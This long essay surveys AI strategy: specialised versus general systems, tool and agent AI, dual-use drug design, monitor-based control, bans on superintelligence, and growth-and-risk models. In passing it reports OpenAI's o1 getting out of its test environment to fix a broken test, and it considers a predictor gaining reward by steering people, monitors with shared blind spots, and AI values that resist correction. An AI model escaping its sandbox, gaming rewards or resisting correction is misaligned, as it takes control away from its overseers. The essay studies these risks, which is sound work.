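Supporters of specialisation think its advantages will outweigh those of generality. *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026), a blog post, reproduces the abstract of a paper by Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues, who call AGI a flawed way to think about AI's future. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* predicts that coordinated small models will beat large ones on narrow tasks. Aguirre suggests devoting half of a computing budget to general training and half to one field. He also points out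 that companies already train small, cheap models on the output of large ones. But a small model trained on this output depends on an existing large one, so Aguirre's accounting rules add the large model's training to the small one's total.

Agents present a harder problem. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that systems that can act have an economic advantage over systems that only advise, because a person doesn't have to approve and carry out every step. He also argues that agents can learn better because they can choose what to learn from.

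Turning a tool into an agent may take very little work. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), an agent differs from a chatbot in that it can directly access things like files and browsers, and run code. The same model can therefore be a tool for one customer and an agent for another. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, says that training can also produce initiative that developers never asked for. It describes how OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

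*From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that developers could in theory separate capability from agency, but expects commercial pressure to push them to build autonomous systems. It also warns that even a system that only answers questions might be unsafe. If developers reward it for accurate predictions, it could earn more reward by making the world more predictable or by steering people towards easier questions.

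*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) responds with a design that separates a passive predictor from the software around it, which can search databases or run simulations under rules that people audit. The predictor learns from the results, but its training never rewards it for changing the world. Another defender of AI tools argues that large models trained only to predict will do most of the intellectual work anyway, so the part that acts can stay small.

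These designs could work for a developer who wants a passive system, but they don't stop someone else from copying the predictor and connecting it to tools that let it act. To prevent that, developers would have to keep control of the model and refuse some uses that customers will pay for. Liability could give them a reason to refuse, but only in countries that enforce it.

### The same skill in medicine and weapons

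Narrow AI can also be dangerous. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes how Urbina and colleagues had a drug-design program search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents. The researchers did not synthesize any of the molecules, so the experiment shows that a program can suggest poisons quickly, but it doesn't show how easily someone could produce one. The program was neither general nor autonomous, and it found poisons using the same ability to predict toxicity that helped it avoid harming patients.

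Aguirre makes an exception in his scheme for cases like this. He would regulate an expert virology system more strictly even if it were narrow and passive. He would also restrict the public release of powerful models, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they download. Hospitals and drug companies could still use such systems under supervision. These restrictions would sacrifice some of the benefits, since researchers outside approved institutions would lose access.

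Dual use also affects the order of stages. A plan that puts medicine first and security later would spread skills in biology before protections against their misuse were ready.

### Speeding up protection

One response to this problem is differential technology development, which aims to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Drexler recommends work on AI safety, models that predict what people would approve of, and ways to detect people who intend harm. Aguirre would fund secure chips and use AI to rewrite existing software so that engineers can prove it secure.

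The order in which technologies are invented matters because protection takes time to put in place. Suppose researchers will invent a vaccine for a whole family of viruses in 10 years and a cheap tool for designing such viruses in 12. If factories need 18 months to make enough vaccine, people will have protection six months before the threat arrives. Now suppose AI makes all research twice as fast but doesn't speed up the factories. The vaccine comes after five years and the design tool after six, so people have no protection for the first six months of the threat. If AI speeds up only the vaccine research, people have protection five and a half years before the threat arrives.

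The strategy needs people who can tell in advance which technologies will be protective and which dangerous. A program that predicts how a virus will mutate could help either a vaccine maker or an attacker. The strategy also needs money for protections that may not be profitable, and the resulting advances must speed up dangerous technology much less than protective technology. Secure software and better ventilation against airborne disease meet that last condition more easily than advances in general AI.

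### Using AI to make AI safer

AI could also speed up safety research, which both moral views favour. In Bostrom's main example, raising safety progress from 10 to 50 per cent a year would cut the risk at launch from 18.6 to 3.4 per cent.

One proposal is to have passive systems check active ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a scientist AI that would estimate the probability that an agent's next action breaks a safety rule, and block the action if that probability is too high. Drexler would use many competing critics and monitors, so that people don't have to trust any single one.

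This works only if the monitors make different mistakes. If each of three monitors misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three will miss about one in twenty, and adding more monitors will hardly help. Monitors trained on similar data will probably share some blind spots.

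Another approach is to have each generation of AI help align the next. Aguirre doubts that this can work. He imagines a fern that persuades a child to look after it. The child instructs an older child, and so on up to the head of General Motors, who has no particular reason to care about ferns. Even if each handover had a 95 per cent chance of preserving the original aims, ten handovers would preserve them only about 60 per cent of the time. To do better, people would need to check each new system without relying on its predecessor's assessment.

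Mathematical proof offers a check of that kind. An AI could write a program together with a proof that it has some property, such as always obeying a shutdown command, and a simple program could verify the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI. Engineers can already produce such proofs for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre hopes that AI will extend them to much larger programs. But a proof covers only the property that people thought to write down, and nobody has yet precisely defined safe behaviour for a general AI.

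### How far each benefit can be separated

AI seems able to advance medical and scientific research without superintelligence where the question is clear, data are plentiful and people can check the answer. Predicting protein structures, as AlphaFold does, meets all three conditions. General models short of superintelligence can probably do much more, including reviewing literature, programming and suggesting experiments. The malaria vaccine in Amodei's example could come from this kind of work. Distributing it would still take money and health workers, which AI doesn't supply by itself.

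Growth of 20 or 30 per cent a year does not look achievable without superintelligence. If every tool needs a person to direct it, output is limited by the number of people and how much each can manage. Tools that doubled everyone's output in ten years would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth, which would be extraordinary but far below those rates. Sustaining growth of 20 or 30 per cent would probably require systems that can replace workers and be copied at will. RAND, an American research organisation, models that possibility as an "Agent World", as opposed to a "Tool World" in which AI only assists people. Slower growth might be shared more widely, though. Aguirre cites economic modelling in which wages rise while AI takes over parts of jobs, then collapse once it can do nearly all of them.

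Amodei's virtual biologist falls on the same side, because anyone who had it could assign it to AI research instead.

Nobody knows whether ending ageing requires superintelligence. Ageing involves many processes at once, and testing whether a treatment works takes decades. There is no quick benchmark like CASP, which assesses protein structure predictions. Well-directed narrow tools might be enough, or progress might depend on connections between fields that only a much more capable system would find. The same uncertainty applies to raising intelligence, and it is greater for mind uploading, where researchers have no working example to learn from.

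AI tools could change the best time to launch superintelligence even if they didn't end ageing. If they halved the death rate in Bostrom's main example, the best wait would grow from 9.4 years to about 15, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6 per cent to 10 per cent.

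## Putting survival first and the benefits later

Several plans would make the world safe first and pursue the benefits that might need superintelligence later. They differ on how long the first stage should last and who decides when it is over.

### What each plan does first

Ord's plan requires the most patience. In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he divides humanity's future into three stages. People first reach existential security, where existential risk is low and will stay low. They then begin the long reflection, in which they try to work out what kind of future would be best. Finally, they fulfil humanity's potential. Ord expects people to keep seeking knowledge, prosperity and justice during the long reflection, but to avoid any step that could lock in a future before they understood it. One of his examples is redesigning human biology, which may be part of the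 best future but could also destroy something valuable by mistake. Ord's plan therefore lets abundance start early but delays much of transcendence until after the long reflection.

Keeping the risk of extinction low is harder than surviving a single threat. If humanity faced a 10 per cent risk of extinction every century, it would have only a 12 per cent chance of lasting twenty centuries. If the risk started at 10 per cent but halved each century, humanity would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. Existential security therefore requires institutions that keep reducing the risk.

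The advocacy group ControlAI wrote its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, for governments. Phase 0 (safety) consists of laws and institutions that countries could adopt immediately to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 (stability) adds international institutions to keep secret projects and rivalry between states from undermining the ban. In Phase 2 (flourishing), scientists learn to measure intelligence and engineers learn to build powerful AI that is safe by design. The hoped-for benefits include an end to disease and extreme poverty, almost limitless energy and longer lives. In its introduction, *A Narrow Path* calls most AI development beneficial and superintelligence the threat, so work on narrow medical tools could presumably continue during the ban.

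Others want a shorter delay. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay in which six authors, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, propose spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

MIRI (2017) arrived at a similar order by reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. It thought this future would most likely follow a stable period in which people could learn enough to choose well. Before that, the "acute risk period", the years in which AGI threatens to cause an existential catastrophe, would have to end. MIRI expected that ending it would take AGI itself. A careful project with a large lead over its rivals would build an aligned system with only the abilities the job required, then use it for a small set of science and engineering tasks that would remove the danger. The project would need tight security,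 trustworthy leaders and a commitment to the common good, and MIRI believed that no existing project met all its criteria.

MIRI still puts survival first but has since changed its method. MIRI (2024) called for delaying superintelligence "for as long as necessary". MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* asks for a worldwide ban and reports that the institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively. The leaders would start with an "off switch", for which governments would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance how to shut it down. MIRI thinks the alignment problem could easily occupy several generations of researchers.

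Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, puts safety first in a much weaker sense. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he suggests solving the alignment problem and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. But he doesn't ask anyone to stop building more capable systems while alignment is unsolved, and he writes that the takeoff has already started.

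### Who says when it is safe

| Plan | First stage | Test for moving on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential security | Risk is low and will stay low | Humanity, through no named body |
| *A Narrow Path* | No superintelligence for 20 years | Lasting international oversight, then a science of safe AI | Governments and international institutions |
| MIRI, 2017 | A limited AGI ends the acute risk | AGI no longer threatens a catastrophe | The project that builds it |
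| MIRI, 2025 | A worldwide ban | Scientific consensus that superintelligence would not destroy humanity | Governments, guided by scientists |
| Altman | A solution to alignment | AI reliably does what people collectively want in the long term | Developers, within limits set by society |

The passing of twenty years is easy to verify but doesn't show that superintelligence has become safe. ControlAI hopes that a science of intelligence will provide that evidence. Its founder discusses this science in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Nobody can yet predict how intelligent an advanced system will be before it is built, so regulators would struggle to enforce a limit on intelligence.

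Ord's test is also hard to apply. Even if the risk of catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, a decade would pass without one about 90 per cent of the time, so ten quiet years would be poor evidence that the world had become secure. His test for leaving the long reflection is less demanding. People would need to be confident enough about the broad aim before each irreversible step, but they wouldn't have to settle every moral question.

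The scientific consensus MIRI requires before lifting the ban might take a very long time to reach, given that prominent researchers' estimates of existential risk range from 0 to more than 95 per cent. If the chance of reaching consensus were 5 per cent a year, the ban would last 20 years on average and have an 8 per cent chance of still being in force after 50. If the chance were 1 per cent a year, the ban would have about a 60 per cent chance of still being in force after 50 years.

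Altman's plan has the opposite weakness. The companies that want to sell superintelligence would also be best placed to declare alignment solved, and he proposes no independent check.

MIRI's 2017 plan would give one project a great deal of power. A group able to stop everyone else from causing a catastrophe might also be able to impose its own idea of a good future. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against worrying too much about this, because anyone who solved alignment well enough to end the acute risk would have shown unusual competence and good sense, and such people would tend to see why they should leave room for moral growth. That may be true of the researchers, but skill at alignment is weak evidence of restraint with power. A government could also take over the project once it saw what the system could do.

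### Why survival comes first

The main argument for putting survival first is that extinction cannot be undone, while most delayed benefits can still be had later. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be safe or to kill everyone, and twenty years of study would show which. Launching it now gives humanity a 50 per cent chance of surviving. Waiting, and launching it only if it proves safe, gives humanity about a 98 per cent chance of surviving the twenty years, assuming a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year.

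About a fifth of the people now alive would die during the twenty-year wait. Someone alive today would on average have a 50 per cent chance of receiving the benefits if the launch were immediate, and a 40 per cent chance if it came after the wait. But by waiting, people avoid a 50 per cent chance of dying at once, and later generations almost certainly get to exist.

The example assumes that study gives the right answer and that people act on it, so the delay needs to include a research programme.

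MIRI also argues that ending the emergency first would give people time to correct their ideas about the long-run future. Almost nobody can say with confidence what the best future looks like, and people who have to choose one during an emergency are likely to make mistakes in both what they aim for and how they pursue it. Some of those mistakes would be permanent. This argument would hold even if the only danger were a hasty choice by people with good intentions.

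Both arguments hold only if the first stage eventually ends and leaves people free to pursue the delayed benefits.

### A temporary ban that never ends

Humanity could survive for millions of years and still suffer an existential catastrophe if it could never fulfil most of its potential. For this reason, Ord does not want humanity to give up technological progress permanently.

How much people would lose under a permanent ban on superintelligence depends on what other tools can do. If other tools could end ageing within a century, several generations would lose their chance of a much longer life, but later people would still get it. If only superintelligence could end ageing, the ban would deny that chance to everyone. Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that a superintelligence people could control might bring abundance on a scale that would be impossible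 without one. Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, also seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after people have enhanced human intelligence.

A ban could become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom describes how this could happen through hyperbolic discounting, the habit of giving far more weight to what happens now than to what happens even slightly later. He compares it to deciding to go swimming and then balking at the cold water. Each time a launch date arrived, people would think "not today".

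A small example shows why they might never stop postponing. Suppose launching carries an immediate danger worth 6 units and later benefits worth 10, and each year of delay reduces those benefits by 1. A consistent planner would launch now, for a net gain of 4, instead of next year, for a gain of 3. But suppose people count anything in the future at half its value. Launching today then seems to them a net loss of 1, because the danger counts in full and the benefits count as only 5. Launching next year seems a net gain of 1.5, half of 3. So they postpone, and a year later they postpone again for the same reason.

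Bostrom's other mechanism can cause repeated delays even if everyone is consistent. The people in charge may always be of an age and state of health that make a long wait attractive. By the time their chosen date arrives, similar people have replaced them and have their own reasons to delay.

In his timing model, a change of generation isn't enough to make the wait endless. People with 60 years left want to launch once the risk has fallen to about 13 per cent, whichever generation they belong to, and it eventually falls that far if safety research keeps advancing. The wait becomes endless if research stalls while everyone keeps expecting progress. If the risk were stuck at 20 per cent, leaders who believed that the next year's research would remove a tenth of it would postpone the launch again every year. A body in charge of a ban would therefore need to check whether earlier forecasts of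 safety progress had come true.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this kind of procrastination, because somebody else would launch. He is more worried about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion over timing. A company that uses its lead over its rivals to do extra safety work can pause only until one of them catches up. A national moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. A tightly enforced international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere. This complicates plans that put survival first, because the features that make a ban effective also make it hard to end.

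Governments could reduce the danger by giving the ban an expiry date. It would lapse after twenty years unless they voted to renew it, so those who wanted more delay would have to make the case. But twenty years might be too short. In Bostrom's main example, the risk falls to 6 per cent by then, but it would still be 18 per cent if yearly safety progress were half as great. An expiry date works best if governments review the evidence well before the ban lapses and have a real choice about renewing it.

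### How enforcement could become tyranny

Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a worldwide ban could push the world towards totalitarianism. The people running it would have authority to inspect computers in every country, a cause that seems to justify almost any measure, and no rival state outside their reach.

Enforcement could also become harder over time. If the computing needed for a given task kept falling 2.5-fold a year, as in the image-recognition study that Aguirre cites, a task that initially required 10²⁷ operations, his proposed cap, would need only about 10¹⁹ after twenty years. One good graphics card could do that in little more than a day, so inspectors who began by monitoring a few enormous data centres would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

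This extrapolation is probably too pessimistic, because progress would almost certainly slow if a ban closed the biggest laboratories. But to slow it reliably, governments would have to restrict research into better algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Governments would then be policing what scientists study and publish, which is more intrusive than counting chips. Without such restrictions, a long ban would have to cover more and more machines.

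Defenders of a ban can answer that inspection is very different from tyranny. Inspectors have monitored nuclear facilities around the world for more than sixty years without governing anyone. MIRI proposes restricting advanced AI work to a limited number of secured locations, so inspectors would have no reason to watch most people. The nuclear comparison is encouraging for the first years of a ban but less so for later ones, because AI of a given capability becomes 2.5 times easier to produce every year and nuclear fuel does not.

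How much risk of tyranny people should accept depends on how likely they think extinction is. Suppose that a ban would cut the risk of extinction from 20 per cent to 5, and that a permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The ban would be worthwhile if its chance of producing such a tyranny were less than about 16 per cent. If the ban cut the risk of extinction from 90 per cent to 10 instead, that limit would rise to about 89 per cent. Someone who accepts MIRI's estimate of the danger may therefore tolerate enforcement risks that would be unacceptable to someone who thinks extinction unlikely. Most people now alive would presumably prefer tyranny to death, so both limits would be higher if only their interests counted.

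### A future that survives but achieves little

Humanity could avoid extinction, stagnation and tyranny and still end up with a future far worse than it could have had. The philosopher MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, treats the expected value of the future as a product:

value = chance of surviving × quality of the future if we survive

Surviving here means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or permanent disempowerment. Quality is a percentage of the best feasible future, which MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse define as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

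MacAskill's illustration, which he says is close to his own view, assumes an 80 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future that is 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best feasible future. Eliminating all risk to survival would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would increase the expected value as much as eliminating all risk to survival.

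The ratio changes a great deal with the starting numbers:

| Chance of surviving | Quality if we survive | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 points | 45 points | 9 |
| 10% | 10% | 9 points | 9 points | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points | 0.44 |

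Whichever factor is lower has more room for improvement. For someone who shares MIRI's view that extinction is more than 90 per cent likely, this formula is a reason to turn to quality only if they also think the quality would be below 10 per cent.

MacAskill's figure for quality is low because he thinks a rich, healthy and peaceful world could still fall far short of the best one if its society were wrong about something important without noticing. He and Moorhouse compare the best futures to a small island that a ship is unlikely to reach unless its crew can navigate and mean to go there. On other moral views, many more futures count as close to the best. If the value of a future has a ceiling, as an individual's utility does in Jones's model, a world of abundance and freedom might already be close to it. The last row of the table shows this case, in which survival matters more.

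He also has a reason to discount the futures that safety work saves, because a world that needs rescuing is more likely to be badly run. Suppose half of possible worlds are careful, with a 95 per cent chance of surviving and a quality of 15 per cent, and half are careless, with a 65 per cent chance of surviving and a quality of 5 per cent. The worlds that survive without help then have an average quality of 11 per cent, while those that safety work would rescue average 6 per cent, because most of them are careless.

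MacAskill claims only that quality belongs "in the same ballpark of priority" as survival, not that it should come first. He gives tractability, or how much progress a given effort produces, as the best argument for favouring survival. By his numbers, a one-point rise in quality is worth eight times as much as a one-point rise in the chance of survival. If the same money buys more than eight times as many points of survival, survival work is still the better use of it. Nobody has measured how many points of either a given sum would buy, but it is much easier to name a way to make an AI system safer than a way to make the next million years 1 per cent better.

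He argues that the quality of the future is more neglected than survival, since almost everyone has a selfish reason to avoid a catastrophe and few people have one to improve the distant future. He is right about people's motives, but they have not led to much spending on preventing an AI catastrophe. The estimate that the whole world spent $50 million on this in 2020 suggests that survival was badly neglected too.

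The formula also implies that, starting from 80 per cent survival and 10 per cent quality, raising quality to about 10.13 per cent would justify an extra percentage point of extinction risk. This is uncomfortable, because one point of risk means about 82 million deaths in expectation among people now alive. MacAskill doesn't think people should maximise value by any means necessary, and he accepts that special duties to those alive today generally favour survival. But the calculation that produces the factor of 36 leaves out those duties, so the figure can't settle how to divide effort between survival and quality.

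Supporters of putting survival first also reply that improving the world can wait, because a world that has reached existential security can spend centuries on it. Ord's long reflection and MIRI's stable period both follow this reasoning. MacAskill doubts that there will be such a pause by default. He expects choices with lasting effects to come soon, including who controls advanced AI, what values it has, who owns resources in space and what rights digital beings receive. If people make those choices while building superintelligence, they will have partly determined how good the future can be before they have secured survival.

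Much of the work MacAskill recommends would also make survival plans safer, including preventing autocracy after AGI, making commitments explicitly temporary, and slowing the period in which AI rapidly improves itself. But one recommendation could make those plans more dangerous. He wants advanced AI to have good values of its own as well as being corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. If those values turned out to be wrong, they could make the system resist correction.

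MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to any particular picture of an ideal society. He aims instead for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can reach a very good future without knowing in advance what that future is. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral outlooks could flourish, people would make major decisions after careful thought, and many possible futures would remain open. The long reflection is one version of it. A twenty-year ban could lead to viatopia if it ended on time and left power widely spread. If an unaccountable world authority ran the ban, it would move society further from viatopia, even if it prevented extinction just as well.

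## Putting economic growth and medicine first

The opposite plan puts the benefits first, in the belief that a richer and healthier world would handle superintelligence better. One argument is that people will pay more for safety as they get richer, so growth now should lower the risk later. The other is that if medicine keeps people alive longer, they lose less by waiting for safer AI.

### Why wealth might buy safety

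The argument about wealth borrows from environmental economics. According to one well-known theory, pollution rises as a country industrialises, then falls once its people are rich enough to prefer cleaner air to buying more goods. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) applied the idea to human extinction. A working paper followed in 2020, and Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell later rebuilt the model.

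*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a model in which the hazard rate, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe, depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity passes through each level of technology once, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. If the dangerous levels take 100 years to cross, at a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, humanity has an 82 per cent chance of getting through. If technology moves twice as fast, the crossing takes 50 years and the chance rises to 90 per cent. Speed can't hurt in this model, because it shortens the exposure if the danger eventually fades and makes no difference if the danger never fades, since catastrophe is then certain.

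That leaves open why the danger should ever fade, so they add a planner who can buy safety. Let A be the most that people could consume with current technology, and x the share they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for it or by forgoing risky kinds of production. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ sets the overall level of danger, and α and β say how strongly it responds to technology and to the share consumed. In the main example α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people go on consuming the same share, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep their old level of consumption and put the whole gain into safety, x halves and the hazard rate falls by half. This option exists only because β is larger than α. Otherwise, people could not keep the danger down without letting consumption collapse.

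While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rate rises as technology advances. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, as in Jones's model. Eventually the planner starts giving up some consumption for safety, and the hazard rate begins to fall. Even a planner who cares little about the distant future makes this trade, but humanity can survive indefinitely only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls too slowly to keep an eventual catastrophe from being certain, and if γ is below 1, the hazard rate levels off above zero.

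Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with growth of 2 per cent a year, γ at 1.5 and a present hazard rate of about 0.1 per cent. In their simulation, the hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving from today onwards. An immediate jump of ten years' progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The planner eventually gives up most potential consumption for safety. In the long run, the share of potential output that people consume halves about every 58 years, so consumption grows by 0.8 per cent a year while technology grows by 2 per cent. Even so, the hazard rate falls by only 0.4 per cent a year, and roughly nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, which they consider far too low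 because it omits the cost of safety regulation. A figure a thousand times larger would still be only about 0.1 per cent of world output. Low spending today is consistent with the model, whose planner has not yet started spending on safety. But the model implies that spending will rise steeply from around 2050, which can't be checked in advance.

### When faster growth raises the risk

In the original draft, the hazard rate rises with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety, but consumption has the stronger effect. With Aschenbrenner's illustrative numbers, doubling both raises the hazard rate by about 7 per cent. To keep it level, people would have to multiply safety spending by about 2.5 every time consumption doubled. They can do so by moving workers and scientists into safety, as long as research keeps producing enough new ideas. If it doesn't, or if consumption raises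 the hazard rate much more strongly than safety spending lowers it, catastrophe is inevitable. Aschenbrenner called this case "surprisingly possible" on the evidence he had.

The growth also has to last. In his simulation, doubling population growth from 1 to 2 per cent for 30 years makes the economy permanently larger, and humanity's chance of survival rises from 19.3 to 20.8 per cent. A boom that leaves no lasting wealth, with 40 years of faster growth followed by 40 years of none, lowers it by 0.17 points. (The chance of survival is so much lower than in the later paper because the risk stays high for centuries. Neither figure is a forecast.)

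In the draft, faster growth raises the yearly danger for hundreds of years before lowering it, which makes the result hard to apply to AI. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that people who worry about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100 years, and over that period the simulation shows only the added danger. Much faster growth would compress the centuries into decades, as someone replied, but the most likely source of such growth is advanced AI itself, so people would take on its risks before they had the wealth to pay for safety. The argument works better for growth from other sources, such as trade, education or AI tools too weak to be dangerous.

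Trammell and Aschenbrenner also limit their result to balanced growth, in which every technology speeds up together. They give a counterexample in which protective measures improve with time, regardless of how fast technology advances. Humanity can then survive if technology advances slowly enough, but speeding it up makes catastrophe certain. AI could be like this if alignment research depends on a few people having ideas in sequence, while companies can accelerate AI itself by buying more chips.

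Some danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. If doubling the pace of development doubles the yearly risk, the total risk doesn't change, because the work takes half as long. If it triples the yearly risk, the total rises by half. Good policy can offset some of this added risk when one safety measure covers every experiment under way, as monitoring sewage for new viruses does. Protective equipment lacks this advantage because each laboratory must buy its own.

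In the newest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the conclusion differently, saying that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high", which implies that growth can also be too fast. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) explains that faster growth shortens the time people are exposed to existing dangers, but raises the danger from development if risk climbs more than in proportion to speed. Suppose existing dangers pose a 4 per cent risk at today's pace and new development adds 1 per cent, and that doubling the pace halves the first figure and doubles the second. Doubling the pace then lowers the total from 5 per cent to 4. But if development adds 16 per cent, halving the pace lowers the total from 20 per cent to 16.

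The case for speed therefore depends on how dangerous AI development is compared with everything else. In the 2024 simulation, the benefit of a ten-year jump disappears if creating it adds a one-time extinction risk of about 1.1 per cent. Jones cites surveyed AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 and 10 per cent. Anyone who accepts estimates that high can support both faster growth in general and slower progress in frontier AI.

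Defenders of growth can still argue that stopping is dangerous too, since nuclear weapons and engineered viruses would remain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that permanent stagnation at any constant level of danger makes catastrophe inevitable, but it could come very late. In the forum discussion, one defender of the model guessed that the present risk might be 1 per cent a century, and that stopping growth would lower it only to 0.8 per cent. At 0.8 per cent a century, humanity would take about 26 centuries to accumulate the 19 per cent risk that Ord expects from human activity in this century alone, most of it from technologies that don't exist yet. Also, few people who want to delay superintelligence want to stop all growth.

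The hardest assumption to defend is that somebody chooses the right amount of safety for the whole world. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects that fear of a rival can drive governments to spend on war and dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". Even a rich country will keep building dangerous technology if it expects to be conquered when it falls behind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a bad enough policy failure would overturn their result, and they cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal. They also say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because in their model growth makes the world safer through regulation.

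### Medicine that makes waiting cheaper

In Bostrom's timing model, if medicine reduced the number of people who die each year, fewer would die during a delay in developing AI, so people could wait until the risk was lower. This argument doesn't require anyone to become more cautious.

Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years, without any help from a deployed AGI. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI. As many people would die during that wait as die in 9.5 years at the current death rate, since it would consist of five years at the full rate and 45 years at a tenth of it. People could start planning for a longer wait as soon as they expected the medical advance.

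The next table applies this to his main example, in which the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. It shows the life expectancy of people alive today.

| Launch | Risk at launch | Without new medicine | With a 90% lower death rate after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 9.4 years | 18.6% | 910 years | 1,004 years |
| After 20 years | 6.1% | 813 years | 1,135 years |
| After 32 years | 1.7% | 640 years | 1,163 years |
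| After 50 years | 0.3% | 429 years | 1,144 years |

With the medicine, the best wait is about 32 years. A 50-year wait would reduce the life expectancy of people alive today by less than 2 per cent with the medicine, but by more than half without it. If safety research removed only 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best wait with the medicine would be about 53 years. So if the medicine arrived, people who consider only those alive today would have much less reason to disagree with people who also consider future generations.

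With Bostrom's death rate, however, the medicine is worth waiting for only if it arrives within about 16 years. If it will take longer, people alive today do better by launching after 9.4 years.

The table also equates a 90 per cent cut in the rate of ageing with a 90 per cent cut in deaths, which overstates the benefit. An 85-year-old who stopped ageing tomorrow would still have about a 10 per cent chance of dying each year, and would probably not live another ten years. But most people are young, and if everyone's risk of death stayed where it is now, at least two-thirds of people alive today would still be alive in 50 years. Slower ageing would therefore make a long wait tolerable for most people, though not for the old.

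Bostrom doubts that any of this will happen quickly. New treatments have to go through long clinical trials, and reaching enough patients to change the world's death rate takes longer still. Most deaths today are caused by ageing and other medical problems, so the non-medical benefits of near-AGI systems would hardly change the death rate. He thinks a sudden change in the rate around the time AGI arrives would more likely be an increase. He finds a breakthrough against ageing more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

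He also finds that when the death rate falls to its post-AGI level as soon as AGI exists, the best pause gets longer, "but not dramatically so". That is partly because he assumes that most of the safety progress comes early in the pause, and partly because he discounts the future by 3 per cent a year. At that rate, a benefit 50 years away counts for only 22 per cent of its value, which favours a shorter pause even when few people are dying. With a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, the best pauses are longer, especially when the initial danger is very high.

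On Amodei's timetable, the medicine that would make it easy to wait for AGI arrives only after AGI, because AGI develops it. That medicine could still make people more patient about moving from AGI to superintelligence, but only if developers were able to stop in between.

### What AI has delivered so far

Both arguments depend on AI producing benefits large enough to change how people live. By autumn 2026, companies were using AI heavily, but the measured benefits were small relative to that use.

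Software is the clearest example of this. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. MIT Sloan described the study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Releases may have risen less than coding because writing code is only part of the work. If coding took a little over a third of the effort behind each release, doing it 2.8 times as fast would increase releases by about 30 per cent, and even instant coding would increase them by less than 60 per cent. The lack of a corresponding rise in downloads also makes it doubtful that the extra releases benefited many people.

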